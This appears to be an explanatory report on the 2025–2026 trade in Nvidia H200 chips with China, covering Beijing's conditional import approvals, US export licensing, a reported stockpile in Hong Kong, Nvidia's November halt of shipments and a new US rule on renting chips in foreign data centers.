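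## Beijing's limits on H200 purchases

Few H200 chips had reached mainland China by December 2026, mainly because the Chinese government kept them out. No American bill had stopped the sales by then. A US export license lets Nvidia send chips to a Chinese buyer, but the buyer also needs Beijing's permission to import them. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes the two as separate approval systems.

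Beijing does not appear to have published any rule on H200 imports, and Chinese officials have said little about them in public. The day after Trump's post, the foreign ministry made only a general statement about cooperation. In July 2026 Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, said that China's position on US chip exports had been consistent and that it opposed the "politicisation" of technology, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Neither statement made clear whether Chinese companies could buy the chip. Most of what is known about the policy comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, the Financial Times or The Information, a technology news site.

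### From the first reports to the customs instruction

On 9 December 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing two people, that Chinese regulators were discussing how to allow limited access to the H200 (Reuters summary, carried by the radio station WHBL). Buyers would probably have to apply for approval and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs, according to Firstpost's *China to keep an eye on what Nvidia sells* (2025). The consultancy Trivium China thought the H200 would be "a more tempting import" for Beijing than the weaker chips Washington had previously offered, according to Semafor's *China to allow limited imports of advanced Nvidia chip* (2025).

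A month later, on 8 January, Nusca (2026) relayed reports that China had told technology companies to pause their H200 orders. On 13 January, the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its new license rule, Chinese officials called technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. That week the customs authorities also told customs agents, who clear goods for importers, that the chip could not enter China.

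*China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard, reports both instructions, citing unnamed sources. One source said the officials' wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", but that this could change. The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was temporary. Reuters could not establish whether it applied to existing orders, totaling more than 2 million chips.

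The words "unless necessary" allowed exceptions. The Information reported that officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research with universities.

### The conditional approvals

The exceptions soon became much larger. On 28 January Reuters reported that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that other companies were waiting for the next round. The approvals came while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026), which carries the story, adds that nobody outside the government knew its criteria for approving purchases.

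DeepSeek received a similar approval that week. Reuters' sources said the industry and commerce ministries had cleared all four companies but the conditions were not yet final, according to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*. Huang told reporters in Taipei on 29 January that Nvidia had received no word of the first three companies' approvals and that he believed China was still finalizing the license. One source considered the conditions too restrictive, according to the finance site Parameter.

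The approvals fit the system the Financial Times described in December, in which a company can buy the chip only if it makes a case for an exception, though they look like a reversal of the customs instruction from two weeks earlier.

In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that the H200 had yet to produce any revenue in China and that the company did not know whether Beijing would let any of the chips in. Nvidia left China out of its sales forecast.

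### The terms reported in July

On 8 July 2026 The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. Each company would have to say how many it needed and why. The government had not settled on a total, but it might be less than 200,000. The report relied on two unnamed people. A separate source confirmed the general plan to the South China Morning Post, according to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*

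Beijing wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to prioritize Chinese chips for inference (generating answers), according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This split suits the chips, since Huawei's 950DT is a fair substitute for the H200 in inference but not in training. Inference also gives Chinese chipmakers a market that grows as more people use chatbots.

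The July plan, which news outlets described as an easing, could let in more H200s than had previously entered China, but less than half of what Beijing had conditionally approved in January.

| | H200s | Value at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders, reported in December 2025 | more than 2 million | more than $54 billion |
| Conditional approvals for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, January 2026 | more than 400,000 | more than $10.8 billion |
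| Possible total under the July plan | less than 200,000 | less than $5.4 billion |

Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, put the July figure at less than half of what Chinese companies had requested. That is true of either earlier number, but it greatly understates the gap if the orders for 2 million chips still stood. By then Washington had licensed almost 580,000 Nvidia chips, so Beijing's limit was tighter. For comparison, The Straits Times noted that a single data center can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

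### How Beijing controls a purchase

Four government bodies take part, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, seems to have the most say. In January, one of Reuters' sources said that the industry and commerce ministries granted approvals while the NDRC set the conditions. By August, the NDRC had to approve each purchase individually, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The NDRC may have taken over the decision, or the two accounts may describe different stages of one process. Customs authorities enforce the decisions at the border.

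Suppose ByteDance wants 20,000 H200s for a training cluster. Nvidia needs a US license, and ByteDance has to apply in Beijing, stating how many chips it wants, what they are for, and why Chinese chips would not do the job. For a large training run, it can reasonably point out that Huawei's chips are slower and that DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a run on them. A request for chips to run an existing chatbot would be much harder to justify.

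ByteDance might also have to buy Chinese chips. TRT World reported in January that officials had discussed making a quota of domestic chips a condition of import approval. At a hypothetical ratio of one Chinese chip for every H200, the company would have to order 20,000 Chinese chips. It is not clear that Beijing ever adopted a quota.

Unless the NDRC approves the purchase, the chips can reach Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, but not the mainland. The commission can block a purchase without refusing it, by asking for more information, leaving the conditions unfinished or not replying. Unlike BIS, it has no public timetable for H200 decisions, and companies have no written rule to appeal to.

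This arrangement suits the government because officials can tighten or relax the policy in a few days, as they did in January, without amending anything. They can also approve one company's purchases while making another wait, and they avoid publicly refusing something that Trump said Xi had welcomed. The arrangement makes planning very difficult for Nvidia and its customers, since a company cannot design a data center around chips that may arrive next month or not at all.

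### The condition that most chips stay outside the mainland

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China, and that companies were supposed to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland. Although the chips also needed US licenses, Beijing set this condition. The Standard (2026), carrying Reuters' summary, reports that the United States had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 chips each, but that Beijing wanted the hardware outside the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers. The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland* also attributes the requirement to the Chinese government.

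These accounts all draw on the same Financial Times report, which cited two people with knowledge of the matter, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. But the American rules support the report. BIS's January rule made licenses easier to get for chips going to China and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in most other places, so a US condition that sent the chips abroad would contradict the rule. In November, Reuters' own sources said Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports into the mainland.

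If a company may bring 10,000 of its 100,000 chips into mainland China, 90 percent of its allowance has to stay outside. The American limit may be lower than 100,000. The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* notes that Bloomberg had reported a cap of 75,000 chips per company in March and that no source had documented an increase. Under that cap, about 87 percent would have to stay outside the mainland.

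Regulators told companies they could ship the other chips to Hong Kong and use them there. Hong Kong handles more than half of China's chip imports, worth about $124 billion between January and May 2026, according to The Next Web. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so a chip shipped there counts as an export to China.

Engineers in Beijing can use a computer in Hong Kong over a network, but Hong Kong has too few data centers to hold the chips, and companies worry about the power supply, as Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* reports. One source told the Financial Times that everyone needed the chips but that it was hard to find a way to use them in Hong Kong. Permission to use an H200 there is therefore much less useful than it sounds, and the mainland's data centers remain open to Chinese chips such as Huawei's. The condition also leaves Beijing with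 a reserve of H200s nearby, which it could admit quickly if Chinese AI companies fell too far behind.

Lenovo and other companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips seem to have expected the limits to ease somewhat. In mid-August they told Chinese customers they could order H200 products again, subject to the NDRC's approval.

### Explanations for the restraint

The best explanation for Beijing's limits is that it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. Beijing reportedly asked buyers why they could not use a Chinese chip, considered a quota for Chinese chips, and steered inference toward them. In May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the Chinese government was blocking purchases because it was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing for the lack of sales, but The Next Web noted that his account fits a plan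 Beijing drafted in June for $295 billion worth of domestic AI data centers.

One objection to this explanation is that Huawei could already sell every chip it made. The protection makes more sense as a promise to investors and programmers that Nvidia's chips will not flood the market in later years. The 2 million H200s that Chinese companies ordered would have provided more than twice the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output.

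Beijing also had good reason to fear another American cutoff. In 2025 the US banned sales of the H20 to China and then allowed them again, and the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would cancel existing licenses. AsiaOne links the import limits to concern about dependence on US technology.

But a possible cutoff is also a reason to buy as many chips as possible while they are available, since an H200 keeps working after its license policy changes. Chinese companies did the same with high-bandwidth memory. Fear of a cutoff can explain why Beijing would not want its companies to run their everyday services on Nvidia chips, but it does not explain well why about 600,000 H200s would be left in storage in Hong Kong.

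Chinese officials have talked more openly about security. The internet regulator raised concerns about the H20 in July 2025, and The Straits Times reported that Beijing also cited cybersecurity risks with American AI chips generally. The H200 arrangement gave suspicious officials more reason for concern, because every licensed chip passes through an American laboratory on its way to China. Members of Congress were also promoting a bill to make exported chips traceable.

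Still, the pattern of approvals does not suggest that officials consider the H200 dangerous. If they believed it contained a hidden means of spying or sabotage, they would have little reason to approve 10,000 of them for ByteDance, whose apps hold data on hundreds of millions of Chinese users, or to let mainland engineers work on thousands more in Hong Kong. Limiting the number of chips does much more to preserve a market for Chinese chipmakers than to prevent a breach. Security could be a stronger motive for restricting purchases by government offices and operators of critical infrastructure, which have more to lose and less need for large training clusters.

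In January, Reuters raised the possibility that the restrictions were a bargaining tactic for talks with Washington. A desire for a better chip than the H20 cannot explain limits on the H200, which is already better. Beijing could have been holding out for Blackwell chips or for concessions on something other than chips, but none of these reports describes a specific demand. The longer the limits lasted without a known demand, the less they looked like a negotiating position. Beijing could still trade them away, even if it maintains them mainly to help its own chipmakers.

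Analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post in July described the limited purchases as a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of training chips and give Chinese manufacturers more time. Shi Shenchang, an export control lawyer in Shanghai, thought Beijing might allow H200 imports because domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power soon. On this view, the government had been protecting its chip industry all along and reduced that protection when it began to hurt AI companies.

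### Demand and unofficial prices

The AI companies ordered about three times as many H200s as Nvidia had in stock in late 2025. Chinese laboratories, like American ones, were struggling to find enough computing power to train and run new models, and the largest companies were spending billions of dollars on data centers.

In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the US limits. At list price, the orders came to more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. Orders do not guarantee deliveries, and Beijing had turned companies away from a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, a year earlier. But the companies probably would not have ordered so many weaker cards if Chinese chips could meet their needs.

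Some buyers paid intermediaries instead. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, one person told Reuters. That was about three times the price a year earlier. At $27,000 each, the eight chips would cost $216,000, although a server also needs processors, memory and networking equipment. The person said sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars from China.

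On 21 October, Northwestern Polytechnical University named a supplier in a public tender for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000, EconoTimes reported. That is more than twice the reported official price, but well below the 750,000 yuan per chip that the server quote implies. The university is on the US Entity List, so a supplier could not properly provide it with chips licensed under the January rule. The tender result does not show where the cards came from or whether they arrived.

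These data are limited, since one figure is a single person's account of an asking price and the other covers two cards. In October 2025, Washington barred the H200 from China and the only supply was smuggled. A year later, the server cost three times as much, even though American law allowed the sale and hundreds of thousands of chips were waiting across the border. Stronger demand for AI chips everywhere may account for part of the increase. But buyers would have had little reason to pay such prices if Beijing had let them collect the chips in Hong Kong.

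### What Sacks's remark implied for the US strategy

On 12 December 2025, four days after the announcement, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the chips. "Apparently they don't want them," he said, and he thought this was because "they want semiconductor independence". In a social media post the next day, Sacks explained that he had been referring to the Financial Times report about an approval process, according to Advisor Perspectives.

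That report described limits on purchases, so "rejecting" was too strong. The remark was also wrong about the companies, which were ordering H200s in very large numbers, but it has proved largely accurate about what the government wanted.

Sacks's plan to challenge Huawei in its home market could work only if Chinese companies were free to buy Nvidia's chips. The Chinese government controlled that choice, and it had good reason to refuse if it understood that the sales were meant to weaken the country's leading chipmaker. Bloomberg summarized Sacks as saying that China had figured out the strategy.

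The terms reported in July were in one respect worse for that strategy than a complete refusal. Chinese companies could use H200s to train better models, the task for which they most lacked a good substitute, while Huawei and other domestic chipmakers kept the market for inference. But 200,000 H200s would add only about 7 percent to the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated were available to China, so Beijing's limits also prevented most of the increase in computing power that China hawks had feared.

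## Licenses, deliveries and Nvidia's halt

By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any. The first shipments left by mid-July, and in November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping. Its licensed sales to China over that period were less than $3.3 billion. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 each, that is enough for about 120,000 H200s, while Washington had licensed almost five times as many.

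### The licensed buyers

Reuters's sources named Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the companies approved by May. In July a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne reported three more buyers, including a unit of the Chinese telecoms equipment maker ZTE. The approvals it described covered both Nvidia and AMD chips, so it is not clear that all three could buy H200s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also seems to have used the licenses to limit each buyer to a reported 75,000 or 100,000 chips. Ten buyers at 100,000 each would total a million H200s, more than the roughly 850,000 that Nvidia could send under the rule's 50 percent cap, while ten at 75,000 each would stay within it.

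Most buyers seem to have been approved for fewer chips than either limit allowed. The records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November list almost 580,000 approved Nvidia chips, an average of about 58,000 per company if there were ten buyers and all the chips were H200s. Tencent and its subsidiaries are an exception, with 150,000. Their total fits the reported limits only if it includes AMD chips or if each subsidiary had its own limit.

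A license also does not require anyone to buy the chips. A Chinese company could ask Nvidia to apply for a license to export 75,000 chips, hoping that Beijing would allow them in, and then order none.

### Pressure to approve

In November The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of the report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

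A department that disagrees with a license can appeal but cannot block it alone, so overruling an objection is not irregular in itself. It would be more serious if Kessler had kept departments from appealing, or if the departments had objected to particular buyers because of intelligence about them.

The Information reported that the pressure came in "recent months", but the approvals in the House committee's records end in May. BIS may therefore have granted more licenses over the summer and autumn, which would put the year's total above 580,000.

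Kessler had defended his department's record before the same committee on 14 July. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China". He complained that the department had not added a Chinese company to its export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Kessler replied that it was important to enforce the existing list.

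The gap in new listings directly affects H200 sales, because a company on the Entity List cannot qualify for case-by-case review. Two people told Reuters in June that the department had held off on listing DeepSeek, the memory manufacturer ChangXin and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks. They said the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Leaving DeepSeek off the list also kept it eligible for H200s.

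Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the wider policy after the House committee released its records. He said Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). His department had just helped write a new rule on chips in foreign data centers, so he was presumably arguing against going beyond that rule.

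### The first deliveries

Kessler told the July hearing that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few". His count included Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. He said the department had given Congress a confidential list of the applications and their status, but he did not describe its contents.

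Larger deliveries followed within weeks. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China. One person told Reuters that several major internet companies had obtained about that many by early November.

Ten thousand H200s would make a useful training cluster, though a small one by the standards of the largest AI companies. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in about 18 days. They have about an eighth of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to Huawei's data center at Horinger.

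Three people also told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes. They did not say how many, or whether those chips had left the United States under a license.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

On 6 November Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia, the Hong Kong government, two Chinese government bodies and four Chinese technology companies did not respond to its questions.

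If Kessler's account in July was accurate, nearly all of these chips arrived within the next 16 weeks. That would be about 37,000 a week, or a third of Nvidia's average weekly output of all chips in 2026, as estimated by Epoch. Every licensed shipment also had to pass through an American laboratory on the way. Nvidia would not have needed to make new chips, since it reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025.

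The 50 percent cap, as BIS summarized it in the Federal Register (2026), does not rule out a stockpile of this size, even though chips in Hong Kong count toward the cap. If another 50,000 chips had gone on to the mainland, making 650,000 in all, Americans would need to have received at least 1.3 million H200s. CNAS estimates that they had received 1.7 million.

The licenses are harder to reconcile with the stockpile. Records through May show that BIS had approved fewer than 580,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could have legally sent 650,000 only if BIS had approved at least 70,000 more and buyers had used essentially every license in full. The committee's records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes.

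### What Nvidia sold

On 17 November Nvidia put its Chinese sales of licensed Hopper products at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. In August it had forecast $108 billion in total revenue for the quarter, assuming none from data center computing chips in China. The Hopper sales were equal to about 2 percent of that forecast.

Nvidia had earned no revenue from the H200 in China by May, and Hopper sales there made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter to July.

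| Period | Licensed Hopper sales to China | Equivalent in H200s at $27,000 |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 2026 | none from the H200 | none |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | less than $890 million | less than 33,000 |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | about 89,000 |
| Total | less than $3.3 billion | less than 122,000 |

These are upper estimates of the number of H200s, because licensed Hopper products can include the H20 and some of the revenue may have come from other parts of a server. The number also depends on the price per chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives a price range for the H200 that goes up to $35,000, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy about 69,000.

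Prices on the unofficial market are much higher, but they are a poor guide to Nvidia's sales because most of the markup goes to intermediaries. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking about $112,500 per chip for an eight-chip server. At that price, $2.4 billion would correspond to only about 21,000 H200s.

### Can the sales and the stockpile both be right?

The sales fit the reported deliveries well. If five companies each received 10,000 H200s, Nvidia's revenue from them would be about $1.35 billion. Some of that might fall in the July quarter, but the October quarter's revenue alone would be enough for all 50,000 chips and another 39,000, which could be in Hong Kong or with smaller buyers.

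The $2.4 billion that Nvidia reported for the quarter is too little for it to have already sold a stockpile of 600,000 chips. At $27,000 each, those chips would have brought in $16.2 billion, almost seven times as much. The average price would have to be $4,000 per chip to match the quarter's figure, or about $5,500 to match the entire year's licensed sales. No reported price for an H200 is close to that low.

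Nvidia might still own most of the chips. Companies generally record revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, so H200s that Nvidia had moved to Hong Kong but not handed over would not yet count as sales. Chinese buyers had good reason to insist on delaying the handover while Beijing was withholding approval. But Nvidia would have owed up to $4 billion in import duty when the chips passed through the United States, with no refund if Beijing never let them in. That would have been a large risk to take on deliveries it had left out of its forecast.

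The chips could also have reached Hong Kong without licenses, after Nvidia sold them to customers in other countries. Nvidia's accounts would then include the sales, but not as licensed sales to China. Smugglers have moved large numbers of Nvidia chips, but it is hard to see why they would store 600,000 of them while waiting for an official import permit when mainland buyers were paying several times the normal price.

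Reuters's two sources may instead have been describing chips licensed for China, not chips already in warehouses. Their number is close to the almost 580,000 Nvidia chips that BIS had licensed. That explanation would fit Nvidia's revenue and the "Approved, not shipped" label in the records, but it contradicts Reuters's plain description of chips stored in Hong Kong.

The last explanation requires the fewest other unlikely assumptions, though nothing in the public record confirms it. Whichever explanation is right, Nvidia's sales figure deserves more weight than the stockpile figure, because it comes from a named executive presenting quarterly results to investors, while the 600,000 comes from two anonymous people. There may well be a large stock of H200s in Hong Kong, but Nvidia cannot have sold 600,000 of them under license and reported only $2.4 billion.

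### The halt

On the earnings call of 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China and that its forecast included none. AsiaOne reported that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The halt in shipments was new information. The forecast alone would have meant little, because Nvidia had also left such sales out of its August forecast and then made $2.4 billion from them.

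Kress was speaking as interim chief executive. Jensen Huang had resigned the week before, as he faced allegations of extramarital affairs with an alleged Chinese spy and two Nvidia employees. He later told senators that he did not believe the woman was a Chinese agent.

The announcement came soon after Huang's resignation, but the resignation may not have caused the halt. Kress did not say when the last shipment had left, so Nvidia could have stopped before Huang resigned, and there were other reasons to stop.

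One possible explanation for the halt was Beijing's limits on imports. If Chinese customs would admit only small batches, Nvidia gained little by sending more chips to the border, especially since it owed the duty on every chip that passed through the United States. This explanation is stronger if the stock in Hong Kong was actually large. It does not fully account for a complete stop, because Beijing had been letting some chips in since the summer.

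Politics in Washington was another factor. Harvey Jones, whom Nvidia had just appointed as its first chair, said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle. He did not give this as the reason for the halt, but it was the closest Nvidia's leadership came to giving one. The company was facing a set of chip bills in Congress and questions about smuggling, and a new chief executive could reasonably decide that the Chinese sales, which made up only about 2 percent of revenue, were not worth the trouble.

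The US government does not appear to have ordered the halt. BIS's January policy was still in place, and Bessent said days later that no further restrictions were needed. Officials may have quietly requested the halt, but there is no evidence that they did.

### The November rule on foreign data centers

BIS filed its rule on remote access the day before Nvidia's earnings call, and the rule took effect on 19 November, two days after the call. It concerns renting newer chips abroad, the main legal alternative to importing an H200.

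Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere, according to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). ByteDance therefore could not buy Blackwell chips for its own data center in Malaysia unless the exporter had a license, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company. BIS did not treat such rentals as exports, a position it had reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

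The guidance, issued on 31 May, angered some Republicans. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why it let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they might have obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that companies without a license should report the violation themselves, which Huizenga called "unacceptable". Kessler also promised "future regulatory action in the area of chips and AI".

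The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the November rule "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule's text. The rule requires a license for the chips themselves if the supplier knows that the data center will rent out enough computing power to Chinese companies. It does not redefine renting as an export.

Suppose a data center company in Japan orders 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and plans to rent 300 of them to ByteDance. The B300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 54,000, so ByteDance's share comes to 16.2 million:

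300 × 54,000 = 16,200,000

This total is above the 12 million threshold, so the supplier needs a license if it knows of the plan. If ByteDance rents only 200 chips, the total is 10.8 million and this part of the rule does not apply.

If the Japanese company starts small and later rents ByteDance another 100 chips, it needs a license itself, even though the chips are already in its building. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies to whoever has the chips by then, including someone who had no part in the original sale. Putting the chips into a Japanese server would not avoid it, because the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a little US content does not apply.

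Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who their customers are, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. This is sensible, because a company can hide its Chinese parent by renting through a subsidiary or a reseller. But like the January rule, the requirement leaves BIS dependent on what private companies discover about their own paying customers.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be hard to police. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, clearly needs such systems, but the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and an operator could tell the difference only if it knew what its customer was running.

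Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold will "face future export restrictions" if they continue without getting a license by February 2027. BIS cannot easily take back chips that went abroad when the rental was legal, so it is threatening to restrict the operators' future orders. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements can be contested.

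Under the rule, BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it could respond with measures including import restrictions and new license requirements. BIS says it is concerned that rented computing power could be used to train models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

The rule could matter more to Chinese AI companies than Nvidia's halt. A B300 has 2.3 times the arithmetic speed of an H200, and companies could rent one without Beijing approving an import. BIS will review applications case by case instead of presuming denial, so it could approve most rentals, as it approved many H200 sales, or refuse them.

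### The position in early December

Huang was running Nvidia again by early December. In *No Red Flags*, a 4 December analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) described him as "back in the chair" but argued that "the status quo is not coming back". They wrote that Nvidia's suppliers and investors were also pulling away from anything related to China.

His return did not by itself restart the H200 trade. Kress's November forecast, which covers the quarter ending in late January 2027, still includes no licensed Hopper sales. Reuters reported on 6 November that Beijing had yet to approve large-scale imports into the mainland.

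SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. The true number could be lower, because newer chips use more power. Even half a million would be about four times the number of H200s that Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales could account for.

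Companies that hold US licenses may also lose them before their chips arrive. Congressional leaders have agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH Act in the annual defense bill, and the act would cancel existing H200 licenses if the final text keeps that clause.
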